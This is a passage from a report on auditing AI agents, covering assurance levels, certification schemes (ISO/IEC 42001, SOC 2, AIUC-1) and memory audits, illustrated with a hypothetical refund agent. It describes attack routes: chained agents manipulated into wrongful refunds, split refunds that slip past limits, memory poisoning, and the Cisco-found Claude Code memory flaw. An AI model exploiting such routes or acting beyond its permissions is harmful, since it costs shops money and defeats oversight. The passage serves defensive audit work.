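| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in policies and safeguards | Negligence; cherry-picked results; practice that departs from policy in the areas examined | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
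| Cannot detect | Gaps between documents and practice; intentional concealment | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; compromised hardware supply | Wholly new evasion techniques |
| Estimated cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | About $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Readiness, as judged in January 2026 | Achievable | Early to mid-2026 | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

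Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates very uncertain, and their dates for the top two levels assume large investments soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of leading models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. A level measures confidence in the audit's conclusion, so an AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor.

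The biggest practical step is from AAL-1 to AAL-2. At AAL-1 the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other fields would not call this an audit, but they do because it still gives better evidence than self-assessment. For the refund agent, an AAL-1 auditor would run test refunds, read the approval policy and interview the manager responsible for it, but would probably not find out if staff ignored the policy. At AAL-2 the auditor would go through months of payment records and ask the staff what they do on a busy day.

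No assessor appears to have announced an AAL-2 audit by early December 2026, though the forecast date has passed. Outside assessment has grown, however. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered agents inside four AI companies over one month, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists another exercise from August to October, without an AAL for either. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes outsiders working inside Anthropic for three weeks and inside OpenAI for six days.

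These engagements do not fit the scale neatly. At Anthropic, the outsider attacked internal monitoring systems, which goes beyond the access in AAL-1, but the work lasted three weeks, a typical length for AAL-1. AVERI, which Brundage launched to promote such audits, may add clearer examples. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* explains that the organisation plans audit pilots but does not aim to become the regular auditor.

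Short engagements limit what even highly skilled assessors can conclude. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that limited access, information and time can reduce both the rigour of outside evaluations and confidence in them.

The scale does not cover most agents. Brundage and colleagues designed it for the developers of leading models and leave out companies that only build on other people's models, such as the maker of the refund agent. They add that an audit of such a company would be fully credible only if the underlying model had also been audited. A shop that buys the refund agent therefore also depends on an audit of the underlying model, which the agent's maker cannot arrange.

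### Right about the part, wrong about the whole

Brundage and colleagues distinguish four kinds of abstraction error, the mistake of judging a whole from one of its parts. The refund agent can illustrate all four.

- Portfolio blindness means judging a company by its most visible system. The auditor examines the agent that the maker sells to small shops and finds the $500 limit in place. The maker also runs a preview version for one large retailer, with a limit of $5,000 and no approval step.
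- Configuration drift means that the system changes around the part that the auditor tested. The model stays the same, but the maker adds a tool for issuing store credit. The approval rule covers refunds, so the agent can now give away $2,000 in credit without asking anyone.
- Non-compositional safety means that safe parts can make an unsafe whole. One agent may correct mistakes in order records, and another may refund up to the value of an order. A customer persuades the first that a $48 order was really for $480 and asks the second for a refund. Neither agent has exceeded its permissions.
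- Boundary mismatch means that security is strong at one entrance and weak at another. Customers cannot get past the agent's login, but the file that sets the $500 limit sits in a folder that any contractor can edit.

Brundage and colleagues conclude that an audit should cover the whole company. That is the right aim, but such an audit costs more and takes longer, and a small agent maker may never be able to pay for it. An auditor can still do a narrow audit honestly if the report lists what was left out. In the store-credit example, "refunds above $500 required approval" would still be true, but a reader or salesperson would be wrong to shorten it to "the agent can't give away large sums".

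### When a finding expires

An audit describes the version of the agent that was examined. Developers change agents often, and even small changes can affect behavior. A new model version may interpret the refund policy more generously, a friendlier prompt may make the agent more likely to give customers what they ask for, a new tool may give it another way to make payments, and wider permissions may let an old mistake do more damage. After any of these changes, the 2,000 clean refunds from the old version are evidence about the new one only to the extent that the two behave alike, which the sampling formula can't establish.

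Before relying on a finding, a buyer also needs to know that the auditor tested the same system the shops use. A company could deliberately supply a more careful version for the audit, or send the wrong build by mistake. The auditor can check the files by calculating a digital fingerprint, or hash, of the software, prompts and settings and comparing it with one from the live system. If even a single character differs, the fingerprints won't match.

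This works less well for the model, because the maker of the refund agent probably reaches it over the internet and never holds its files. Brundage and colleagues therefore include statistical signatures among the methods for AAL-2. In a simple version, the auditor sends the same prompts many times to the audited model and the live one, and compares how often each answer comes back. If the audited model offers a refund in 30% of 200 attempts and the live one in 45%, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Similar answers are weaker evidence that the models are the same, because they could still differ on prompts the auditor didn't try. At AAL-4, hardware checks would help confirm what is running, so the auditor wouldn't have to rely on the company's software to identify itself.

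Even if the tested agent exactly matches the deployed one, that holds only until the next update. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking each part of a company as often as it changes. Governance and safety culture might need a deep review once or twice a year, each release or incident would trigger its own review, and automated monitoring would track the agent's daily behaviour. Charnock, Williams and colleagues go further for the leading developers, recommending continuous assessment with public reports at least quarterly. They accept periodic reviews, with extra ones after important events, only as an interim measure. Some certification schemes, such as the AIUC-1 standard for AI agents, simply set fixed intervals for retesting.

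Audits on fixed dates are easy to administer, but an agent can change the day after a test. Reviews triggered by changes fit the problem better, though someone has to decide which changes matter, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on this yet. Auditing every trivial change, such as a corrected spelling mistake, would be too expensive. Letting the company decide would make the audit depend on the self-assessment it was meant to test.

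The auditor can state in the report what the finding depends on. For the refund agent, the report could name the model version, the fingerprint of the prompt and settings, the list of tools and the $500 limit. The finding would lapse if the maker replaced the model, added any tool that moves money, raised the limit or let software approve refunds in place of a person. It would also lapse after one confirmed refund without approval, or after six months regardless. The maker would have to tell the auditor about changes in advance, and the auditor would compare the live fingerprint every day in case the maker forgot.

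## The standards agents are certified against today

A shop that wants more than the maker's word about the refund agent will probably ask for a certificate. In December 2026 the maker could offer a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI; a SOC 2 report, in which accountants examine a company's controls; or a certificate under AIUC-1, a newer scheme for AI agents. Vendors often show badges for all three side by side, but their auditors examine different things. Fini, a vendor of AI support agents, explains that AIUC-1 covers the agent as a product, while the other two cover it indirectly, through the organisation that builds it.

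### ISO/IEC 42001 and the management of AI

A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to set goals and check whether it is meeting them. ISO and IEC published their standard for AI management systems in December 2023. Its requirements are in clauses 4 to 10.

| Clause | What the company must do | What the refund agent's maker might show |
|---|---|---|
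| 4. Context | Decide whom its AI affects and what the management system covers | A scope statement that names the refund agent |
| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities | A policy signed by the chief executive |
| 6. Planning | Assess and treat risks, assess effects on people and society, set objectives | A risk register with an entry for wrongful refunds |
| 7. Support | Provide staff, training and documentation | Training records |
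| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans and repeat the assessments when things change | A new assessment after adding a store-credit tool |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, run internal audits, hold management reviews | Minutes of a meeting about refund losses |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and their causes | A record of how staff repaired a faulty approval step |

An annex adds 38 controls in nine groups: policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the life cycle of AI systems, data, information for users and others, the use of AI, and relations with suppliers and customers. Some matter directly for an agent, such as those on testing a system before release, monitoring it in operation and keeping event logs. The company decides which controls it needs and records its choices in a "statement of applicability", with a reason for each control it leaves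 out. The auditor reviews those reasons.

Certification has two stages. In Stage 1, auditors from a certification body read the company's documents and judge whether it is ready. Stage 2 typically follows one to three months later, according to StartISO's *Module 5*, a training guide. The auditors then interview staff and sample records to see whether the company runs its system as described. They write up each departure from the standard as a nonconformity. For a minor one, a plan to correct it is usually enough, but the company must fix a major one before it gets the certificate. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year and a full recertification audit at the end. Since July 2025, certification bodies have also had their own standard for this work, which iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) summarises.

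The certificate is a short document with the company's name, the scope and the dates. The audit report lists the nonconformities, but it goes to the company and buyers seldom see it.

None of this establishes that a given agent is safe, mainly because the company sets its own risk criteria. For example, one maker might decide to tolerate wrongful refunds of up to 5% of sales, document its reasons and review the figure every quarter. A competitor might do the same with a limit of 0.1%. Both can conform to the standard, and their certificates will look the same. The auditors also don't have to test the agent themselves. They might only confirm that the maker tests each release and that a manager signs off on the results. If the scope is "development of AI customer-service software", the certificate may cover ten products, and the auditors may have sampled the records of only two.

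The standard was also written for AI systems in general and has no controls specifically for agents. It covers tool permissions, persistent memory and chains of agents only if the company identifies them in its own risk assessment.

A certified management system does not guarantee that every safeguard works, as Anthropic's record shows. The company announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. Four months later the gap in its biological-weapons filters opened, and it lasted until April 2026. The auditors may not have made a mistake, since a company can have a sound procedure for managing risks and still overlook one route into its models.

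The certificate does add evidence of a company's routine practices to its declaration. An outsider has seen that somebody is responsible for the risk of wrongful refunds, that internal audits take place and that failures lead to corrections. A company without these practices could still write a convincing safety page, but it would have trouble passing Stage 2.

### SOC 2 and the controls a company chooses

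A SOC 2 report covers the controls of a service organisation, a company that runs a system for its customers. The criteria, called the Trust Services Criteria, come from AICPA, the American accountants' body, and fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report covers security, and the company decides whether to include the other four.

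Processing integrity covers whether a system's processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised, and a $900 refund that nobody approved is a clear failure of authorisation. But the refund agent's maker can leave that category out, have only the agent's security examined, and receive a clean report that doesn't cover whether refunds were approved.

The criteria are broad, and the company writes its own controls to meet them. For example, one criterion requires a company to restrict access to its systems, which it might do by reviewing all staff accounts every quarter. The auditor judges whether the controls are enough to meet the criterion and then tests them.

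The company also sets the boundary of the system. It can exclude its suppliers' controls, which accountants call the carve-out method. The refund agent's maker would probably exclude the controls of the AI developer that supplies the model. The report also lists what customers have to do for the controls to work. Each shop would have to name an approver and keep the approval step switched on. If a shop switches it off, the maker's report is still correct, but that shop loses the protection.

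SOC 2 reports come in two types. In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the system description is fair and the controls are well designed as of a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, which Fini puts at six to twelve months. A Type 1 auditor visiting on June 30 might read the refund agent's configuration and follow one large refund through the approval step. For a Type 2 report covering January to June, the auditor would sample large refunds from across that period and look for the approvals. Sampling refunds this way comes closer than any other test in these three schemes to checking the maker's claim that no refund above $500 went out without a person's approval.

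A SOC 2 audit produces a report rather than a certificate, although companies often call themselves "SOC 2 certified". The report contains a signed statement by management, the auditor's opinion and a description of the system. A Type 2 report also lists every control tested, how the auditor tested it and the results. Companies usually share the report with customers under a confidentiality agreement.

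When a control fails a test, the auditor records an exception next to it. For the refund agent the entry might read: "For 2 of 60 refunds selected, the log contained no approval." Management can add an explanation, which the auditor does not examine. The auditor then has to decide whether the company still met the criterion, perhaps because another control caught the same errors. There are four possible opinions:

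- An unqualified opinion means that the controls met the criteria in all material respects. The report can still contain exceptions.
- A qualified opinion means that they did so except in a stated area.
- An adverse opinion means that the problems were so widespread that readers should not rely on the controls.
- A disclaimer means that the auditor could not get enough evidence to form an opinion.

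A maker with two missing approvals in a sample of 60 could therefore truthfully tell a shop that it had received an unqualified SOC 2 Type 2 report. The report would list the exception in its table of tests, perhaps eighty pages in. The exception would be worth finding because two failures in 60 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%.

A Type 2 report also covers only a past period. If that period ended in June and a shop signs its contract in November, the maker may offer a "gap letter" stating that its controls have not materially changed since. The maker writes this letter and no auditor checks it, so for those five months the shop relies on the maker's own declaration.

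A Journal of Accountancy article reports warnings from accountants that the push for high-volume SOC services may reduce quality and objectivity. The SOC 2 criteria have no separate requirements for AI agents, though AICPA is taking comments on an update until January 15, 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). Until the criteria change, a SOC 2 auditor will test an agent's resistance to hostile instructions only if the company has made that one of its controls.

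### HubSpot's certificates and its agents

HubSpot, which sells marketing, sales and customer-service software, has a line of AI agents called Breeze. A buyer who checked the Breeze entry in the AI Agent Index would find compliance certificates but very little evidence about the agents themselves, apart from a security firm's test with no published methods or results.

A buyer at the end of 2025 could therefore learn that outsiders had examined HubSpot's compliance, but not how often a Breeze agent follows an instruction hidden in a customer's email or whether it stays within its permissions when a request is ambiguous.

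Procurement departments have asked software companies for these certificates for years to find out who can log in, how the company stores data and what happens after a breach. Those questions still make sense for an agent, and the certificates may be entirely accurate. But no amount of general security evidence can rule out that an agent with a valid login and properly encrypted data will pay a refund it shouldn't.

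HubSpot also belongs to the consortium behind AIUC-1, according to Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author is also a member. A buyer can't judge how Breeze behaves from HubSpot's membership. A certificate for Breeze would be more relevant, because AIUC-1 requires tests of the agent.

### AIUC-1 and the agent as a product

AIUC-1 comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million in funding and a plan to build insurance, audits and certification for AI agents (Fortune, 2025). One of its three founders, Rajiv Dattani, is a former chief operating officer of METR, according to Reinsurance News.

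AIUC sent its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The response includes the text of the standard as released on July 15, 2026, which has 51 requirements in six domains.

| Domain | Requirements | An example that matters for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one shop's data from reaching another |
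| Security | 10 | Prevent the agent from acting beyond its privileges |
| Safety | 12 | Have outsiders test for harmful outputs every three months |
| Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe tool calls and have outsiders test them |
| Accountability | 15 | Keep logs, and name the person who approves each kind of change |
| Society | 2 | Prevent use of the agent for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |

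AIUC decides which requirements apply to an agent based on its capabilities, design and setting, so a text-only refund agent would not need the notices that a voice agent has to play at the start of a call. Requirements that are optional for every agent include flagging high-risk outputs for human review, continuously monitoring outputs across risk categories, and giving users a way to pause or stop the system.

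Within each requirement, the standard distinguishes what a company "should" do from what it "may" do. For tool calls, the company should restrict the agent to approved functions, set rate limits and transaction caps, and log every call. It may also require human approval for sensitive operations, which AIUC calls a supplemental control. A refund agent with a firm $500 cap and no human approver could therefore satisfy the mandatory part. If the company advertises human approval, a shop buying the agent needs to ask whether the company selected that control for the audit. Recording approvals in the logs and making the logs tamper-evident are also optional, but an auditor would need both to show convincingly that a person had approved each large refund.

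Part of the evidence also comes from the underlying model's developer, which tests its own model. These test results are the main control for misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This is practical because the maker of a refund agent can't realistically run biological-weapons tests, but it means the certificate relies on a self-assessment for this risk. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who has written about compliance certificates for years, advises buyers to look closely at the testing behind the safety and society domains, because documentation alone can satisfy some of their requirements.

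### How an agent gets the certificate

An outside firm accredited by AIUC examines the controls. AIUC itself runs the technical tests, reviews the results and the audit, and issues the certificate. The British standards body BSI is one such firm, and its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes BSI's part as an "Operational Controls Audit" of governance, policies and processes.

According to Schellman, the first accredited auditor, the company first chooses which agents to submit, usually starting with the riskiest. AIUC's staff then look for gaps in the company's policies and safeguards and help close them before technical testing begins. The process takes most companies four to eight weeks. Sensiba, another auditing firm, adds that before certification the company fixes any weaknesses found in testing, and that the final audit report goes to AIUC.

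AIUC's submission to the Financial Stability Board includes an example that closely resembles the refund agent. The risk is that an agent attempts an unauthorised refund or uses the wrong payment tool. The auditor collects the settings that restrict the agent's tools, the transaction limits and the records of tool calls. Separately, testers try to make the agent take unauthorised actions, open restricted data and make decisions outside its task. The report gives the pass criteria, the findings, the repairs, the retest and the risk that remains. The buyer then decides whether that risk is acceptable.

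The main advance over the older schemes is the combination of reviewing an agent's settings and attacking the agent. Someone reading the settings would see a $500 refund limit, while someone attacking the agent might find that two $300 refunds on the same order get past it. A management-system audit or a SOC 2 examination could include such an attack but doesn't have to.

The certificate is valid for 12 months, and the agent must undergo technical tests at least every three months to keep it, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from a certified vendor. Quarterly testing suits agents much better than the three-year cycle of ISO/IEC 42001. Under the July version, the maker's own procedures govern changes between tests. A named person in the company must approve a new model, a material change to the prompt, the addition or removal of a guardrail, or any other change that moves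 test scores by about 10% in either direction. AIUC's submission recommends a targeted reassessment after changes like these. Zeltser suggests that buyers ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

AIUC also revises the standard itself. Its July 2026 revision dealt with coding agents, which write and run software. One requirement concerns credentials such as passwords and access keys. The company should detect them when users paste them in, keep them out of generated code and store them securely. Another covers the quality of generated code. The agent should favour database queries that resist common attacks, use established login software instead of writing its own, and avoid risky software packages, for example by checking that a package exists before recommending it. Models sometimes generate plausible names for packages that don't exist,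 and an attacker who registers such a name can get malicious code into a customer's product.

The refund agent doesn't write code, but it holds a key to the payment provider's system, so the rules on storing credentials would be relevant. A buyer needs to know which version of AIUC-1 an auditor used, and AIUC recommends that assurance records include this.

### UiPath's certificate of March 2026

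UiPath, which sells office automation software, provides one of the more detailed public examples. On March 9, 2026, it announced that it was the first enterprise automation platform with an AIUC-1 certificate and named Schellman as the auditor (UiPath, 2026). The certificate covers several products, including Agents, an assistant called Autopilot, and a tool that extracts information from documents. UiPath reports that third-party evaluators tested the products on more than 2,000 "enterprise risk scenarios" and that evaluations will continue every quarter. According to Tarre (2026), in *UiPath secures landmark AIUC-1 certification for AI agents*, the scenarios covered data protection, operational boundaries, resistance to attacks and error prevention.

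UiPath's account of the testing gives the number of scenarios but not the failure rate before or after repairs. Readers therefore can't tell how many scenarios the agents failed at first, or how serious the failures were. A failure rate after repairs would also need careful interpretation. If a company fixes the agent's response to 40 particular attacks and the testers repeat those 40, a perfect score shows only that the repairs work on those attacks. The testers would have to write new attacks to learn whether the underlying weakness is gone.

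The figure of 2,000 is also less conclusive than it sounds. Split evenly across three products and four kinds of risk, it would come to about 170 scenarios per combination. Testers choose scenarios because they look dangerous, so even a known failure rate would not show how often the agents fail in ordinary work. A buyer could still use it to compare two products, or to track one product from quarter to quarter, if the tests were the same.

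Other certified companies publish similar numbers. KPMG (2026) announced in August that aIQ Capture, its platform for collecting knowledge about an organisation, had been through more than 900 technical tests, which included false statements and hostile instructions. aIQ Capture was not necessarily tested less thoroughly than UiPath's products, since the two may do very different things and a "test" may not be the same unit as a "scenario". In *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*, Bramwell (2026) reports that BlackLine, whose agents work in corporate finance, said in November that it was the first platform of its kind to obtain the certificate.

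UiPath had also helped to write the standard, joining as a "founding technical contributor" in November 2025, four months before it announced its certificate. The voice AI company ElevenLabs is also a certified technical contributor, according to its *What is AIUC-1?*. Companies help to draft ISO standards too, and people who build agents know how agents fail. But a company that helps to write the rules can steer them towards things it already does, so buyers should know when a certified company also helped to write the standard.

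UiPath already held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, also from a Schellman audit. Its post about the newer certificate, *AIUC-1 certification*, fairly distinguishes the older certificate's evidence about the company's governance from the question of whether its agents can be trusted under pressure. The post gives a buyer more than a declaration would, because it names an outside auditor and reports that outsiders attacked the products. The buyer would have to ask UiPath for the report to judge how well the products held up.

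### The dispute over AIUC's several roles

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC gains when more companies seek certification, and it has less reason to fail them if failure would drive them away. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when agencies charged the companies they rated and many ratings turned out to be too high.

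He raises two further weaknesses. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what to submit, including which tools and data flows. The vendor also chooses its auditor from AIUC's accredited firms, which compete for repeat business.

AIUC also helps companies close gaps, which adds to the problem. Its staff may advise the refund agent's maker on how to limit payments and then test the limits they recommended. People tend to judge their own advice leniently, and they may miss in testing what they missed when advising. For this reason, ISO's rules forbid certification bodies from consulting on management systems.

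AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC directly bears the losses if a certified agent causes any. The company ties the price and availability of cover to audit results, so that safer agents get better terms. Credit-rating agencies did not have to compensate investors when highly rated bonds failed, so the comparison with 2008 is much weaker if AIUC does pay.

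The strength of this reply depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears, since its incentive is weaker if its insurance partners pay most of the claims. The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* (2025) reported that AIUC works with some of the largest insurance companies to provide the policies, and a podcast episode, GRC Engineer's *AIUC-1* (2026), mentions insurance through Lloyd's of London.

Suppose, using invented figures, that AIUC would earn $50,000 from certifying a doubtful agent that has a 10% chance of causing a $1 million claim. The expected claim is $100,000, so, leaving premiums aside, AIUC should refuse if it pays claims itself. But if its partners pay three-quarters of every claim, AIUC's expected share is only $25,000, and issuing the certificate becomes profitable. The partners could withdraw after a run of bad claims, which gives AIUC a long-term reason to be careful, but this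 check is slower, and claims may arrive years after the fees.

Insurance also covers only some of the harm a buyer cares about. A $1 million payout to fraudsters may lead to a claim, but a customer whose $40 refund the agent wrongly refuses will probably never make one, even if the same thing happens to thousands of others. An insurer can sometimes deal with a risky agent by charging more, while a certifier can only grant or withhold a certificate.

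In its submission, AIUC discloses a commercial interest in outside assurance and warns that relying on a few assurance providers can create "correlated false confidence". It also proposes letting buyers use any equivalent method, as long as conflicts of interest, test methods and findings are transparent. Publishing failure rates for certified agents would be a good way to provide that transparency, because outsiders could then see whether the tests are hard and whether AIUC ever turns anyone down.

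In October 2026, AICPA and AIUC announced a joint assurance certification, which they describe as the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The combination could be useful for the refund agent, since accountants could check six months of payments while testers attack the agent, though it doesn't by itself change who profits from the certificates.

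### The refund agent under each scheme

Even a certificate for the agent doesn't cover every shop that uses it. AIUC itself argues that a provider's certificates don't show whether a buyer has configured and controlled the system properly. The table below applies if the maker has put the refund agent in scope under all three schemes. It uses the July 2026 version of AIUC-1.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 Type 2 | AIUC-1 |
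|---|---|---|---|
| Main object | The maker's system for managing AI | The maker's controls over its service | The agent and the controls around it |
| "Refunds above $500 need human approval" | The maker has assessed the risk and assigned someone to manage it | The approval step exists and is well designed, if the maker lists it as a control | The agent's tools have limits; human approval only if the maker selected that control |
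| "From January to June, no refund above $500 went out without a person's approval" | Not tested as such | Tested on a sample, with exceptions listed, if the control is in scope | Not tested as such; testers attempt unauthorised refunds instead |
| "Stored notes do not lead the agent to break the refund policy" | Not tested | Not tested, unless the maker has a control for it | No requirement mentions persistent memory, so it depends on which tests AIUC runs |
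| "The remaining risk of wrongful refunds is low" | The maker has judged the risk by its own criteria | No conclusion | Findings about particular failures; the buyer decides whether the risk is acceptable |
| What the shop receives | A short certificate | A detailed report, usually confidential | A certificate, and the audit report if the maker shares it |
| Period | Three years, with annual surveillance | A past period, often six to twelve months | 12 months, with tests at least every three months |

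## Auditing an agent's memory

None of the three main certification schemes necessarily tests the maker's claim that stored notes do not lead the refund agent to break the refund policy. To test that claim, an auditor has to trace the notes from the conversations that produced them to the later decisions they affect.

### How persistent memory works

A language model on its own keeps nothing between conversations, so developers add memory as a separate component. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), divides long-term memory into facts, past events and rules for doing tasks. The refund agent might store the fact "Ms Ortiz prefers store credit", the event "On March 3 the agent refunded a broken lamp" and the rule "Damaged goods need no photo". A mistaken rule could do the most harm because the agent may apply it to every customer.

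The agent's software can keep these notes in ordinary files, a conventional database or a vector database. A vector database stores each text with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so a search for "lost parcel" can also find a note about a stolen package.

*Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes the cycle that many memory systems follow. When a message arrives, the software searches for related memories and gives them to a language model along with the recent conversation. The model writes new memories, such as extracted facts, updates to older facts and session summaries, which the software indexes for later searches. The model therefore derives some memories from earlier ones. In one test run, it produced 967 of these derived memories from 2,795 turns of conversation.

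Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, express the process in two lines:

*M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)*

*y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))*

In the first session, the writing mechanism *W* turns the user's input *U* into new entries and adds them to the memory *M*. When the user gives a new input *U′* in a later session, the retrieval mechanism *R* selects entries from the enlarged memory, and the model *G* uses them to produce a response or action *y*. Suppose a customer complains in March that thieves take parcels from her porch, and the agent saves a note. When she reports in June that a phone she ordered is missing, the software adds the note to the prompt with her request, and the model may grant a refund without checking the delivery record.

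Products differ in how they write and retrieve memories. In ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the model saves a memory by calling a tool. In Mem0, a widely used memory system, a separate software component processes the conversation and selects what to keep. To retrieve memories, the software may find the few entries closest in meaning to the request, use another model to select entries, or put every entry in the prompt. With the last method, one false entry can affect any later request.

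### Seven properties to examine

Each row of this table starts with a statement that the maker of the refund agent might publish.

| Property | Company's statement | Test | Quantity measured | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete inventory | "We keep all notes in one encrypted database" | Follow marked records through all the storage that the agent can reach | Stores missing from the maker's list | Stores at suppliers the auditor can't inspect |
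| Control over writing | "Only relevant customer information enters memory" | Send harmless marked content by every route | Share of unauthorised items that the agent stores | Routes that nobody identified |
| Provenance | "Every note has a source" | Trace randomly chosen entries back to a message or tool result | Share traced correctly | Whether the source was truthful |
| Separation | "Shops can't see each other's data" | Plant records at one shop and look for them from another | Records recovered across the boundary | Leaks that depend on rare timing |
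| Retention and deletion | "Customers can delete their data" | Delete planted records, then search for them | Share recovered from each store | Facts that the remaining notes imply |
| Resistance to poisoning | "We filter malicious content" | Let skilled attackers try to corrupt a copy of the system | Share of false entries stored, retrieved and acted on | Attacks that nobody tried |
| Restoration | "We can return to an earlier state" | Contaminate a copy and restore it | Bad entries left, good entries lost, time taken | When a real contamination began |

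### Finding the stores and tracing the entries

An audit starts with an inventory of the agent's memory stores because the auditor can't test a store they don't know about. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists places where traces of a single memory can remain, including raw conversation logs, summaries, vector indexes, lessons the agent has drawn from experience, shared stores and audit records. Documentation can easily omit one of them. Based on a reading of the code, *Forget the Lineage* reports that version 2.2.1 of Mem0 writes the old text of a deleted memory into a history table.

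Files that the maker doesn't call memory can also serve as memory. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), published by the software security nonprofit OWASP, describes a flaw that Cisco researchers found in the coding agent Claude Code. The agent offered to install missing software packages for a project. Once the user approved, malicious content could reach the agent's memory and global settings and influence its work in other projects, even after a reboot. Anthropic closed that path by removing user memories from the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. An auditor who inventoried only the memory database would have missed the settings.

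For the refund agent, the auditor could have a test customer mention a distinctive but harmless phrase, let the agent run for a week, and then search all of the agent's storage for the phrase. A search could miss the phrase if a summary reworded it, so the auditor should also list every service that the agent's login credentials can write to and ask the maker to explain each one.

The auditor then needs to know who can add entries. Customers write to the refund agent directly, but its memory may also take in text from order records, emails, attached documents and other agents. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) describes how the company checks what its Copilot assistant saves. Classifiers remove suspected malicious instructions before the software saves anything, and another check compares each explicit attempt to save a memory with what the user wanted. Microsoft also records memory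 updates in an audit log. This description is more specific than most buyers will get, but it includes no error rates. An auditor would measure these by sending marked content through each route and counting how much of it the agent saved and how many legitimate notes the filters blocked.

Stricter filters can make the agent less useful. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that writing and retrieving memories freely helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities. Because a memory that rejects every entry would pass every security test, the auditor should also measure how well the agent performs ordinary tasks.

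Provenance is a record of where a note came from. An auditor could draw 200 notes at random and try to trace each to its source. Tracing a derived note may take several steps, for example from a rule to a summary to three conversations. If the maker can show only that "the agent" wrote the rule, the auditor can't tell whether it came from the shop's policy or from a persistent customer.

Keeping less data can make this tracing harder. In the Velida article *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents*, a developer describes a health-tracking agent that saves the names of the tools it used but not their results. This keeps malicious results out of permanent storage, but it also prevents an auditor from seeing what the agent found. A maker could keep the results in a separate log that the agent can't read, though that log would need its own deletion rules.

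### Separation between users

Instructions to a model don't reliably keep customers' data separate, because the model can misinterpret or fail to follow them. Microsoft recommends enforcing separation with deterministic systems outside the model. For example, a database might attach a shop identifier to every note and reject any search that lacks the right one.

The main database can pass such a test while another data store leaks. Velida's agent gives each conversation its own section of the database, but all sessions share a temporary cache of tool results. The cache labels some results only by date, so one session could receive data fetched for another. This does little harm in a personal project with one user. If the refund agent's cache labeled results only by order number, two shops that each had an order 1001 could receive each other's customer details.

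The auditor can test for this by creating two shops with overlapping order numbers and customer names, planting different marked records in each, and alternating requests between them. The requests need to be close together because Velida's cache keeps some results for only five minutes. The auditor should also query the vector index directly, because a test of the answers alone would miss cases where the software wrongly puts another shop's record in the model's prompt but the model declines to reveal it.

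AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends alarms for attempts to retrieve memories across boundaries, and simulated poisoning exercises to test the isolation. An auditor can also measure how many planted violations trigger the alarms.

### A deletion test on the refund agent

Some agents only make an old memory less likely to come up, which doesn't meet a request to delete it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, points out that the right query can still retrieve the memory. Even real deletion may remove only the entry the user can see and leave the summaries made from it.

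In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether information deleted from an agent's memory could still be recovered. They inserted random marked strings into chat histories, had the system summarise the histories, deleted the strings by different methods and then questioned the agent to try to recover them. When they deleted only the original record, about 20% of the strings remained recoverable from summaries, roughly the same as with no deletion. Rewriting the summaries from cleaned text, removing the affected text or blacking out the string each reduced recoveries to zero.

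The deletion runs used only 50 histories, so by the formula for clean samples, finding zero recoveries is still consistent with a true recovery rate of up to about 6%. Chen and colleagues looked only for exact strings and didn't search caches or check whether embeddings still held traces. But the difference between deleting the original and deleting the copies is large, and an auditor can reuse the design.

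For the refund agent, the test could go like this:

1. The auditor creates 300 test customers, each with several conversations and a unique marked string, such as an invented delivery code. Each customer also mentions a plausible personal fact, since real people rarely ask a company to forget a random code.
2. The agent processes the conversations as usual, including any overnight summaries. The auditor then checks which strings are recoverable, and from where, before any deletion.
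3. The auditor deletes the records through the same control that a customer would use. A further group of test customers keeps theirs, to show that the search methods still work.
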